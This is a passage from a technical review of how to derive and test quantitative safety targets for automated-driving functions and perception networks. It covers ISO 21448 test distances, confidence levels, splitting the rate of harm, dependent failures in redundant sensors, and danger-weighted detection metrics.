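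The benchmark is strict in that it treats every false braking as a collision, although most end harmlessly. It is also lenient, because it allows a system to cause as many rear-end collisions as human drivers do now. Emergency braking cannot prevent all of those collisions, so such a system would cause more than it prevented.

ISO 21448 requires a safety factor of at least 1 but no particular confidence level, and according to Betschinske and colleagues its example uses only 67%. At that level, the formula gives a test distance of 1.1 million km, compared with 3.0 million km at 95% and 4.6 million km at 99%. Choosing 67% instead of 95% cuts the test by almost two thirds without changing the acceptable rate, so a pass means little unless the developer also states the confidence level.

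Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, the car would have at most a 5% chance of driving the whole distance without an event. It does not mean that a car that passed has a 95% probability of being safe enough, because that probability also depends on how likely the car was to be safe before the test.

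### Why good systems often fail

The formula limits the chance that a bad system passes, but it gives no such protection to good ones. A system twice as safe as the limit should still have about 1.5 false brakings in 3.0 million km, so it passes the no-event test only 22% of the time. The Poisson model gives these chances of passing at 95% confidence:

| Events allowed | Distance (million km) | System exactly at the limit | Twice as safe | Ten times as safe |
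|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

A system must be about 28 times as safe as the limit to have a 90% chance of passing the no-event test. This is the shortest test, but a manufacturer whose system meets the limit could still fail it, so a test that allows one or two events can be worth the extra driving.

The developer has to choose the row of the table before the test starts. Suppose a team plans a no-event test, sees one false braking in the first 3.0 million km and then drives on to 4.7 million km under the one-event rule. A system exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time, because it has two chances. Betschinske and colleagues rule out such extensions for this reason. After a failed test, they would have the developer start a new one, after modifying the system if the event was severe enough to require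 it.

Changes to the car cause another difficulty. The Poisson model assumes a constant rate. Zhao and colleagues note that this fits a finished version of a car in unchanging conditions, but that developers usually update their cars during road testing. A retrained network may fail in different places from the old one, so kilometres driven with the old network are weaker evidence about the new one. Some researchers fit growth models, which assume that failures become rarer as developers fix them. But *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that such models "cannot be trusted a priori", and Zhao and colleagues accept them for planning tests but not for supporting safety claims.

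A limit on false braking also leaves missed braking untested, so a car with its emergency braking switched off would pass. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes a milder version of this problem, in which manufacturers tune emergency braking to produce extremely few false activations and it misses more real collisions as a result. The developer therefore needs a separate criterion for missed braking.

### Separate trials and the rule of three

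The same argument works for a count of separate trials, such as encounters with pedestrians. If a system fails in a share p of encounters, its chance of getting through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that p is below a limit, the tester chooses n so that this chance is at most 5% at the limit:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians, the tester needs 299 encounters without a miss. For 0.1%, the number is 2,995. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of the miss rate a test can support, which is 3 divided by the number of encounters without a miss. After 1,000 such encounters, the tester can claim a miss rate below about 0.3%. The encounters must be independent, so successive video frames cannot be counted separately.

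When accidents are rare, the required test distance becomes impractical. Zhao and colleagues compare their results with a RAND Corporation calculation that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the fatality rate of American drivers. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies the formula for separate trials to single kilometres and argues for a limit between 20 and 1,000 times stricter than the human rate, partly because perception may be allowed only a share of the total risk. A stricter limit increases the required distance by the same factor.

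### Which brakings count as false?

In a no-event test, one disputed event decides the result. During a road test, nobody knows for certain what would have happened if the car had not braked. Researchers also disagree about whether the need to brake depends on the driver's expectations, the danger of the situation or the certainty of a collision.

In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) measured how much engineers agree on whether automatic emergency braking was justified. They ran a simple emergency braking program on drone recordings of real traffic, which produced 358 brakings, and kept 204 after removing incomplete or doubtful recordings. Three people with a background in automotive engineering watched replays and rated each braking on a five-point scale. All three gave the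 same answer for 73% of the events. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.70 on a standard measure for which researchers consider 0.67 acceptable and 0.80 strong. The raters saw only a view from above and might have agreed more if they had seen the view from the driver's seat.

The study also tried a fixed rule, under which a braking is justified only if the car would have hit the object had it continued along its recorded path without changing its acceleration. The rule classed 36 of the 204 brakings as justified and 168 as false, and on average the raters agreed with it more than with each other. But in 18 of the 36, the driver could have avoided the collision with a tiny change in acceleration, so a full emergency braking was arguably unnecessary. Betschinske and Peters recommend using the rule to aid human judgement, but not yet to replace it. For a pass/fail criterion, the developer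 needs to decide before the drive begins what counts as a false braking and who settles disputes.

### Splitting the rate of harm

Treating every false braking as a collision makes the test longer than necessary. Annex C therefore offers a way to divide the rate of harm into parts:

A_H = R_HB · P(E|HB) · P(C|E) · P(S|C)

A_H is the acceptable rate of harm, and R_HB is the acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour, here false braking. The other terms are the probability of being exposed to a situation where the braking can do harm, the probability that nobody can then control the situation, and the probability that the outcome reaches a given severity.

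Suppose the limit is one rear-end collision with an injury per million km. Suppose also that another car is close behind in 20% of false brakings, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, and 50% of the collisions injure somebody. Then 1% of false brakings cause an injury, so the acceptable rate of false braking is 100 times the limit, or one per 10,000 km. Counting false brakings instead of injury collisions reduces the distance the car must drive without an event from 3.0 million km to 30,000 km.

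The saving depends on the three estimates being right. If they come from an older model that braked gently, and the new one brakes so hard that following drivers fail to react in time in 30% of cases, a car that brakes falsely once per 10,000 km will cause three such collisions per million km. That is three times the acceptable harm, yet the car can still pass the test. The confidence level doesn't reflect this error because it covers only the count of false brakings. Betschinske and colleagues acknowledge that the split leaves out the uncertainty of the individual terms.

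Putze and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), make three objections to ISO's formula:

- **The terms leave out conditions.** Severity depends on more than the loss of control. A brief tug on the brakes in town and a full stop on a motorway lead to different injuries, so the last term should also depend on the behaviour and the situation.
- **Several behaviours can lead to the same harm.** In their example, sheets of ice slide off a truck. The car may be hit because it did not recognise the dangerous load and followed too closely, or because it swerved badly once the ice was falling. If a developer allows each behaviour the full acceptable rate of harm, the total can reach twice the limit.
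- **The probabilities depend on the system.** ISO's example treats them as known from field data. But a car that prefers motorways, or that drives itself only in traffic jams, will find itself behind a truck more often than the average car.

They propose adding up every known combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B|T) · P(E|B,T) · P(H|E,B,T)

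The sum corrects the first two errors and shows how many quantities a developer has to justify for the particular car. It is an upper limit because it can count overlapping combinations twice. It assumes that every harm follows from an identified combination, so it cannot cover the unknown hazardous scenarios that ISO 21448 also requires developers to evaluate.

The terms are hard to measure. A table in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) compares traffic data, proving grounds and simulation. Traffic data can supply the probability of exposure, while proving grounds and simulation can show how the car behaves once a triggering condition is present. None of the three supplies P(T), the probability of the triggering condition itself, so the developer would have to find the probability of ice on trucks elsewhere.

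In their reply, Betschinske and colleagues largely accept these objections. They agree that developers must add conditions where the simple chain does not hold, and sum over behaviours where more than one leads to the harm. They still rate the split as ready for use because the method is well documented and needs no further steps. They also regard it as independent of the system's architecture because it relies only on the intended function. That view is reasonable for emergency braking, where a human chooses the route and the system rarely intervenes, though even there the braking force affects whether the driver behind can react. It is much less convincing for a car that chooses its own route, speed and distance, the case Putze and colleagues mainly have in mind.

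### Ten ways to shorten road testing

Splitting the rate of harm is one of ten approaches that Betschinske and colleagues reviewed. They used the braking example as a baseline and judged each approach on whether its effect can be calculated, what could make the result invalid, which steps are missing and how much the tester must know about the system's internals. They describe their ratings as subjective.

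| Approach | What it changes | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the rate of harm | Sets a limit for the behaviour instead of the harm | Neglected dependencies between the terms |
| Splitting the hazardous behaviour | Tests a frequent precursor and its consequence separately | Figures from older systems may not apply |
| Redundancy | Sets easier targets for independent channels | Shared causes of failure |
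| Lower certainty | Reduces the confidence level or safety factor | Weakens the evidence itself |
| Sequential testing | Allows a decision at any point in the drive | Misleading if set up wrongly |
| Bayesian statistics | Adds knowledge from before the test | No agreed way to quantify that knowledge |
| High-yield routes | Seeks out difficult roads and corrects for the choice | No established correction for road tests |
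| Extreme value analysis | Estimates rare events from near misses | Sensitive to the measure of a near miss |
| Virtual road testing | Replays old recordings through new software | New sensors would have recorded different data |
| Scenario-based testing | Combines failures in scenarios with their frequency | No accepted threshold for sufficient coverage |

The difficulty with testing for precursors is that the tester must also show how often they lead to the failure itself. For example, a car brakes falsely only after it has falsely predicted a collision, and such predictions are more frequent than false brakings. Suppose that at most one false prediction in 1,000 leads to braking. A limit of one false braking per million km then becomes a limit of one false prediction per 1,000 km, which the tester can check in about 3,700 km at 97.5% confidence. But the tester also has to demonstrate the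 figure of one in 1,000. At the same confidence, that takes about 3,700 false predictions without a braking, which at the permitted rate means 3.7 million km of driving. The two results together support a claim at 95% confidence, but the tester has saved no driving. The approach reduces the driving needed only if recordings from earlier cars can supply the false predictions, and nobody has established how to show that those recordings represent the new car.

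Strong prior knowledge can shorten a test considerably. Zhao and colleagues' method needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence before road testing that the system is at least 100 times safer than the limit, and assumes the least favourable case consistent with that belief. With 90% confidence, RAND's test falls from 275 million miles to 69 million, and the false-braking test falls from 3.0 million km to about 0.75 million. With only 50% confidence, the false-braking test still needs almost 3.0 million km. Much of the safety argument therefore depends on the evidence for the 90% confidence, which has to come from design reviews, simulation or similar systems.

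A less cautious starting assumption can shorten the test without any evidence. Jeffreys' prior, a common choice, reduces the distance from 3.0 million km to 1.9 million km because it gives more weight to very low failure rates. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a neutral assumption, which gives the original 3.0 million km, until the field agrees on how to include earlier knowledge.

Sequential testing helps most when events occur, since the tester can continue without restarting. It rarely shortens a test in which no events occur. To do so at 99% confidence, the developer would have to accept that even systems meeting a stricter target fail the test more than 92% of the time. Extreme value analysis looks more promising. In earlier studies cited in the review, researchers used it to estimate collision rates from near misses in ordinary driving. Their estimates matched traffic statistics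 and required far less driving than a no-event test, but varied with how the researchers measured danger.

None of the ten fully replaces road driving. Simulated sensors and surroundings are still too unlike real ones to reproduce everything a car may meet, and a proving ground is simpler than a public road. Scenario-based testing, which many researchers expect to dominate, needs road data to show how often each scenario occurs and whether the set of scenarios is complete. The review's conclusion carries some weight because it goes against the interest of the supplier Continental, which would benefit from shorter tests but funded the work and employed two of its six authors.

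For level 3 systems, the calculation used for driver assistance gives test distances that are too long to drive in practice. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification on the safety of automated driving systems, which states that an amount of test driving similar to that for current level 2 (driver-supervised) systems "seems appropriate". That amount is affordable, but it does not follow from the calculation.

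## How can a target for one component be derived from a limit for the whole system?

A limit such as one false braking per million kilometres applies to the whole car. To derive a limit for one network, engineers divide the permitted risk among the possible causes of harm and calculate how often the network may err without exceeding its share. The calculation depends on a model of how single errors combine into a dangerous failure, and a different model can change the network's target a thousandfold.

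### A network that reads "No Entry" signs

Pai does the whole calculation for the aircraft system that looks for "No Entry" signs on the ground and warns the pilots if they taxi towards a restricted area. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the system is a second barrier, and engineers rate a missing warning as a minor failure. US aviation guidance allows a failure of that severity once per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety assessment of the system, by Dmitriev and colleagues (2024), allows the network's misses to cause 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Aircraft are assumed to meet two such signs per flight on average, which halves the limit to 2 undetected signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

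An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot needs to react to a sign, and another 20 metres while braking. If the network has to recognise the sign from 85 metres away, that leaves about 1.2 seconds, or 12 images, for detection. The software after the network confirms the sign if at least 6 of the 12 images contain a detection, in any order, so the system fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.

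Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If each miss is independent of the others, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution:

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(12 − k), for k = 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 12 images are misses. The result equals the budget of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds p down to 0.1, which gives about 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the budget. The network may thus miss the sign in one image out of ten, although the system may miss only one sign in 5,000. The corresponding test requirement is a recall of at least 0.9.

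The target depends heavily on the confirmation rule. The maximum miss rate would be about 0.17 if the rule required 5 detections, and about 0.08 if it required 7. A looser rule makes the network's target easier to meet, but it also allows a few false detections to trigger a warning. Pai excludes false detections by assuming that nothing in the scene resembles a "No Entry" sign, and concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

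The choice of formula also affects the target. Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution and chose 5 detections and a miss rate of up to 0.19. With those values, Pai's formula gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, which is twice the budget.

A test can only estimate the miss rate, so Pai also calculates how much data it needs. The measured rate may differ from the true one by at most 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and the chance of a larger difference may be at most 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded measurement whatever its distribution, gives the number of samples:

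n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 · 0.012²) ≈ 26,400

Pai describes this number as pessimistic. The usual normal approximation would require only about 6,800 samples at a miss rate of 0.1. Both figures assume independent samples.

One of Pai's other requirements fits the budget less well. It limits the share of misses among the 12 images of a sign to 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. Three misses out of 12 exceed that limit, although the system would still confirm the sign easily. A network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would fail this requirement for about 11% of signs even if its misses were independent.

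### Twelve images of the same sign

The binomial formula treats the 12 images like 12 tosses of a coin. But they show the same sign in the same light within about a second. A network that misses the sign in one image because of glare will probably miss it in the next one too. The following three networks all have a miss rate of 0.1, so they would all score a recall of 90% in a test on single images:

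| How the misses occur | Signs not confirmed | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 0.005% | A quarter |
| In all 12 images for 1% of signs, otherwise independently | 1% | 50 times |
| In all 12 images or in none | 10% | 500 times |

Even very rare complete misses can use up the budget. At a miss rate of 0.1, independent misses use a quarter of it, so the network may completely miss only about 1.5 signs in 10,000. Complete misses at that rate would raise the overall miss rate from 0.1 to 0.1001, a difference far too small for a test with a tolerance of 0.012 to detect.

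A developer could set a target that is safe however the misses are related. The network misses 12p images per sign on average, and the system fails only if the network misses at least 7, so the system can fail on at most 12p/7 of signs. Keeping that share within 2 in 10,000 requires a miss rate of about 0.00012 per image. That rate is probably out of reach for a single camera and is roughly a thousand times stricter than 0.124, which is achievable only because it assumes that misses are independent.

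Pai admits that the assumption is false, since successive images are correlated and the network responds to each in a fixed way, but gives two reasons for using it. First, random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, so a network verified to meet all the requirements will also meet the budget. Second, the binomial formula is used only to define the requirements. Developers must verify them on real, correlated image sequences and may not use the formula to do so.

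The first part does not justify the target of 0.1, because the all-or-nothing network in the table meets the limit on single images and still exceeds the budget by a factor of 500. The second part is sound, because Pai keeps the original budget as a requirement for the component as a whole, and the all-or-nothing network would fail that requirement. But showing with 95% confidence that the component meets it requires about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure. The target of 0.1 is therefore useful for rejecting poor networks early, but the safety evidence has to come from the test on whole approaches.

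### Three sensors and one vote

Redundant sensors raise the same problem, as the three-sensor car in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* shows. To estimate how often each sensor misses a pedestrian, Werling and colleagues do not simply divide misses by encounters, because that would give a sensor without any misses a failure probability of zero. They start from the assumption that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely and update it with the test results. The average of the updated distribution is:

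p = (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

The sensors' 0, 1 and 2 misses in 1,000 encounters thus become 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss the pedestrian. If they fail independently, the probability is:

P(no braking) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

A tester who ignored the design and only watched whether the car stopped would need about 91,000 successful stops in a row to reach the same estimate. Werling and colleagues round this to 100,000 and conclude that knowing the design reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

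The figure of 1.1 in 100,000 is an average and has no confidence level. Replacing each sensor's estimate with its upper 95% limit raises the result to about 6 in 100,000. This is cautious, because the three sensors are unlikely to all be at their limits, but it shows how much uncertainty remains after 1,000 encounters.

Engineers can also run the calculation in the other direction, from a limit on deaths to a target for each sensor. In a second invented example, Werling and colleagues consider a traffic jam in which a stationary vehicle partly blocks the car's lane. The car meets this situation once every 50 hours. If it does not react, it always crashes, and 10% of the crashes kill somebody. The developers allow this scenario to cause one death per billion hours, so the probability that the car fails to react may be at most:

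p = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 · 1 · 0.1) = 5 · 10⁻⁷

The limit for the whole system is one failure in 2 million encounters, and testing the whole car against it would take about 2 million successful trials. With two-out-of-three voting, three equally good and independent sensors would meet this limit if each missed about 4 vehicles in 10,000. By the same estimate, showing that a sensor meets that target would take roughly 2,450 trials without a miss. The sensors in the pedestrian example are not good enough, since their combined failure rate of 1.1 in 100,000 is 22 times the limit.

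The saving disappears if the sensors share even a rare cause of failure. Suppose that some condition, such as spray from a truck, blinds at least two of the three sensors in a small share of pedestrian encounters:

| Encounters with a shared failure | Car fails to brake, per 100,000 encounters | Chance that a test of 1,000 encounters includes no shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 100% |
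| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 101 | 37% |

In the last row, the car with three sensors is no better than a car with only the best of them, yet more than a third of such tests would include no shared failure. By the rule of three, 1,000 encounters without a shared failure show only that the rate of such failures is below 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 such encounters, which is more data than the redundant design was supposed to save. In the example of the blocked lane, a shared cause that occurs once in 2 million encounters would use up the entire allowance.

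Werling and colleagues note that radar and laser scanners both sometimes fail to distinguish a stationary object from its background, and that slippery roads can make a backup system fail along with the main one. To make joint failures rarer, they train each sensor's network on a separate dataset. Where they can name a shared cause, they split the test data by that cause and estimate each sensor's failure probability with and without it. For example, if the laser scanner and the camera each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 on dry roads and 1 in 20 in heavy spray, the probability that both miss a pedestrian is 1 in a million on dry roads and 1 in 400 in spray. If spray occurs in 1% of encounters, the average is about 26 in a million. Multiplying the two sensors' overall miss rates would give only about 2 in a million.

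This method works for causes that someone has thought of. Other models add a general allowance for dependent failures, but Werling and colleagues point out that its size is hard to estimate because these failures are so rare. Besides a target for each sensor, the system therefore needs a limit on how often two sensors may fail together. This limit is usually harder to test than the individual targets.

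### From the accident rate to the video frame

Pai and Werling and colleagues take the system's budget as given or assign it by judgement. Other researchers focus on how the accident rate relates to the component's performance. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why this matters with two sample claims from an earlier template for safety cases, that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template does not connect these claims, so a reader cannot tell whether 87% accuracy is enough to keep the vehicle within the crash limit.

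Their own template starts with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception and divides it in several steps:

1. **By dangerous pattern.** Each pattern combines a driving situation with a sequence of errors that would cause a crash in it. For instance, a car waiting to turn left fails to detect an oncoming car over several frames and pulls out.
2. **By factor.** The limit for each pattern depends on how often the situation occurs, how often the sequence of errors occurs, and how often the two together lead to a crash. The developer must also show that the list includes all the dangerous error sequences for that situation.
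3. **By perception condition.** Rain, for example, gets a limit of its own, weighted by how often it rains.
4. **By frame.** The limit on the error sequence becomes a limit on errors in single frames, such as failing to detect a vehicle within 20 metres.

The last step produces numbers that a developer can measure in an ordinary test of the network. The component's target then includes only errors that can cause harm, so a missed vehicle 200 metres away in a car park need not count.

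The third step lets a developer accept more errors in one condition if there are fewer in another. Suppose the limit for the dangerous error sequence is 10 per million left turns, and it rains during 10% of those turns. If the network produces the sequence in 5 of every million dry turns, it may produce it in up to 55 of every million wet ones. But if the manufacturer sells the car in a city where it rains during 30% of left turns, the average rises to 20 per million, twice the limit, even though the network has not changed. A target derived this way is valid only for the weather and traffic assumed in the calculation.

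The fourth step raises Pai's difficulty again, because a developer has to know how errors cluster over time to derive a limit for single frames from a limit on a sequence of errors. Salay and colleagues define their patterns over whole sequences, for example as drives in which the network misses a nearby vehicle in at least 30% of frames. A developer can therefore count dangerous sequences in recorded drives and use the single-frame limit as a supplement. This is safer than using the single-frame limit alone, but it requires many more recordings.

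Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, start from accident statistics. They take over two earlier estimates of the human accident rate, about 6.8 accidents per 10 million hours from American data and 1.5 per 10 million hours for German motorways. They then treat different kinds of perception error differently:

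- **Missed and invented objects** get a limit on their probability. The calculation multiplies the same kinds of probability as ISO's split of the rate of harm, with the perception error in place of the hazardous behaviour. The sum over both kinds of error must stay below the accident rate.
- **Errors in position or speed** get a limit on their size. The researchers feed increasingly large errors into a simulated driver model and find the largest one that keeps the severity of a collision acceptable.
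- **Errors in classification**, such as mistaking a truck for a car, count through the errors in predicted movement that they cause.

Adding the risks of missed and invented objects avoids the problem with Pai's and Werling's calculations. If either error alone can cause harm, the probability that at least one occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, however the errors are related. Dependence is dangerous when several things must fail together, as with redundant sensors or repeated images, and a calculation multiplies their probabilities. A reader can therefore judge many derivations quickly by finding where they multiply failure probabilities and asking what evidence supports independence there.

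The method has other weaknesses. It gives planning and actuators no share of the risk, on the grounds that developers can verify these deterministic parts thoroughly in simulation. This assigns the whole accident rate to perception, which makes the targets for perception more lenient. The method also gives no share to errors in position and speed that are below their size limit, although these small errors can still contribute to accidents. The probability of dangerous situations comes from aerial recordings of congested Chinese highways, while the accident rates come from the United States and Germany. A manufacturer would need both figures from the region where it plans to sell the car.

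The target for a component also depends on the driver model. Yu and colleagues point out that a more robust planner allows more lenient requirements for perception. A cautious planner that keeps a long distance from the car ahead has time to correct a late detection, unlike an aggressive one.

Yu and colleagues use Shapley values for the level below perception, such as a single sensor or tracking module. Shapley values come from game theory and divide a joint result among participants according to each one's average contribution over all the orders in which they could join. They randomly disturb a component's inputs, fit a model to its reactions and calculate how much each input affects the result. The method requires no knowledge of the component's internal structure and, unlike some earlier approaches, does not assume a particular way of combining sensors, such as a vote.

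The earlier studies they review reach widely different results. Oboril and colleagues translate a vehicle limit of 1 failure in 100,000 hours into a limit of 5 missed objects in 100,000 hours, but consider no other perception errors. Berk starts from a perception limit of one missed object and one false detection per billion hours and derives acceptable error rates for the sensors. Qiu and colleagues compare four ways of combining sensors, with and without correlation between the sensors, and find that correlation is important for overall reliability.

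Some of the vehicle's limit is also needed for causes other than perception. In an example in Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024*, the consultancy exida subtracts the rate of random hardware failures, typically 1 per 100 million hours at ASIL D, from the total before considering performance limitations. The interim target for a frequent motorway scenario is only 2 per 100 million hours, so a developer who left out hardware failures would considerably overestimate what remains for the network.

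Two further proposals stay close to the standard's process. Patel and Jung report that *Acceptance Criteria, Validation Targets and Performance Targets* (Hofmeister and Kinalzyk, 2023) traces acceptance criteria to performance targets within development under ISO 21448, and that Reisgys, Joos and Fricke (2025) break quantitative risk criteria down into targets for verification and validation. Neither work examines whether a component that meets its target in one condition also meets it in another.

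### Driving without a separate detector

All of these methods require a component that reports the objects it detects. An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into a path or into steering and braking commands, and its developers train it as a single unit. None of its stages has to output whether a pedestrian is present, so a tester cannot count missed pedestrians. Its errors are also harder to define. An image of a stop sign has one correct label, but a driver approaching a parked van may reasonably slow down, move over or both.

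Some end-to-end networks also output a list of detected objects, and testers can count the objects missing from it. But a low count is weak evidence of safe driving. The network might list a pedestrian and still drive towards her, or leave her off the list and brake anyway.

A developer can instead treat the end-to-end network as one component and apply the vehicle's limit for each scenario to it. In the example of the blocked lane, the network is allowed to fail at most once in 2 million encounters. Without separate sensor channels to combine, the developer again needs about 2 million successful trials, and may need new ones after retraining the network. Werling and colleagues call relying only on tests of the finished vehicle the "Approval Trap".

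An architecture that Werling and colleagues published in 2025 suggests a way to use derived targets in a car driven by an end-to-end network. In the simplified version, a "comfort channel" does the normal driving and has no safety-critical function. Three separate channels, one for each type of sensor, check whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If at least two of them request emergency braking, the car brakes regardless of the comfort channel's output. Werling and colleagues note that the design resembles two other recent ones, Doer/Checker/Fallback and Primary/Guardian/Fallback. An end-to-end network could replace the comfort channel, and the derived targets would then apply to the checking channels, which still detect objects and have measurable miss rates.

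The network would also need a target, because the risk depends on how often the guard has to intervene. Suppose the limit for the whole system is one harmful event in 10 million hours. If the network creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, the guard may fail in at most 1 of 10,000 such situations. If the network creates one every hour, the guard may fail in at most 1 of 10 million. The rate of guard interventions could therefore serve as a performance target for an end-to-end network. Testers can measure this rate on the road, but it leaves out dangerous situations that the guard fails to detect, so they have to find those by other means.

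This calculation again multiplies two failure probabilities, which assumes that the failures are independent. Fog that causes errors in the driving network may also cause the guard to fail, and in that case the guard fails most often when it is needed. The guard also protects only against the hazards it checks for. A check on the distance to obstacles does not stop a car from running a red light at an empty junction.

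Yu and colleagues' use of Shapley values might also help, since it does not require a known internal structure. Engineers could use it to find which camera or radar input most affects an end-to-end network's driving. The resulting requirements would cover input quality, such as the tolerable amount of image noise, but would not limit the network's own mistakes.

Language models that interpret camera images or propose a manoeuvre in words are harder to assess, because many choose each word partly at random. The same image can produce a correct answer once and a wrong one the next time. Pai's failure probability counts each input as either right or wrong, but for such a model each input has its own probability of error, which a tester has to estimate by running the same image many times. Developers can remove this randomness by always selecting the most likely word, but they still have to decide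 which sentences count as wrong. For example, "Slow down, there may be someone behind the van" could be a correct warning or a false detection. A guard that checks only the resulting path and speed does not have to interpret the sentence.

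## Which measurements have been proposed as criteria?

Researchers have proposed six kinds of measurement as criteria. Some estimate how often the component makes dangerous errors, while others show only how thoroughly it was tested or developed. Burton makes a similar distinction between measuring a failure rate directly and examining the model for weaknesses. He thinks a safety argument usually needs both, because no test can sample enough of the inputs a car may encounter.

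The pass rules in this table are invented examples:

| Measurement | Possible pass rule | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy, weighted by danger | At most 1 dangerous miss in 1,000 encounters | Safety performance |
| Robustness | 95% of test images keep the right answer under any small change in brightness | Stability near the tested images, but no failure rate |
| Neuron coverage | The tests activate 90% of neurons | Thoroughness of testing |
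| ODD coverage | The tests include every pair of conditions | Thoroughness of testing |
| Uncertainty and monitoring | A monitor catches 95% of wrong outputs and rejects at most 1% of right ones | Safety performance, if the tester counts wrong outputs |
| Process evidence | An independent reviewer accepts all the required documents | Thoroughness of development |

### Detection accuracy, weighted by danger

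Ordinary recall treats all missed objects alike. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. One remedy is to weight each object by its criticality, a number for how dangerous it is. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) defines a safety-weighted recall:

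R = Σ κ′ (detected objects) / Σ κ (all real objects)

The criticality κ is calculated from the annotations, and κ′ from the detector's output. Suppose a scene contains nine distant cars with a criticality of 0.1 each and one close car with a criticality of 1. A detector that misses only the close car has an ordinary recall of 90% but a weighted recall of 47%. If it misses only one distant car instead, its ordinary recall is still 90%, but its weighted recall is 95%.

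Errors in position also differ in danger. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a variant of intersection over union called EC-IoU (ego-centric IoU). It gives each part of the labelled box a weight:

w = (distance to the centre of the box / distance to that part)^α

Parts closer to the car therefore count more. For example, a vehicle might be 4 metres long, with its rear 8 metres ahead. A predicted box of the right size has an IoU of 0.6 whether it is 1 metre too near or 1 metre too far away. With α set to 2, its EC-IoU is about 0.66 if it is too near and 0.54 if it is too far away, because the box that is too far away leaves the closest metre of the vehicle uncovered.

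Kaul and colleagues, from CARIAD and the University of Freiburg, convert errors into braking. If a missed object keeps a constant speed, the deceleration that the car needs to avoid hitting it is:

a = Δv² / (2 · (R − Δv · t))

Δv is the speed at which the gap closes, R is the distance and t is the reaction time, set at 0.3 seconds. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 30 metres ahead must brake at 4.4 m/s². The full method also allows for objects that speed up or slow down. Each miss is assigned the highest required deceleration, a, that occurs while it lasts.

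The score for a false object is the average braking it would cause multiplied by its duration, which gives the speed the vehicle would lose unnecessarily. One false object that lasted 19 seconds would have slowed the vehicle by 7.2 m/s (26 km/h), even though the braking would never have exceeded 1.6 m/s².

These scores have physical units, which makes thresholds easier to justify. Kaul and colleagues call a miss critical if it requires braking of at least 4 m/s², and a false object critical if it slows the car by at least 2.5 m/s. A developer could then limit the number of critical misses per 1,000 encounters. The limit can also apply to consecutive misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracker loses an object after nine missed detections in a row. Five more misses lead to a crash, so the dangerous error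 is a run of 14 misses.

In an earlier simulation study, Liao and colleagues found that adding a safety score to a detection score made it track the simulated car's collision rate more closely. Mean average precision had a correlation of 0.70 with the collision rate, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), a common combined score, had a correlation of 0.81. Averaging NDS with the safety score raised the correlation to 0.93. The safety score is the share of an object's visible area that the predicted box covers, multiplied by the ratio of the true to the predicted distance, with the ratio capped at 1.

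Liao and colleagues (2026) added EC-IoU to the training of SparseDrive, an end-to-end network that also outputs a list of objects. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. The NDS also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a developer choosing between the two versions by NDS would have picked the one with more collisions.

Weighting can also change the result of a comparison. The same study tested whether a laser scanner at the roadside helps a car's own scanner. The shared system scored 10.5 percentage points higher than the car's scanner alone on ordinary average precision, measured from the car's viewpoint. The lead shrank to 0.7 points when EC-IoU was used to decide which detections counted as correct, because the shared system tended to place objects slightly too far away.

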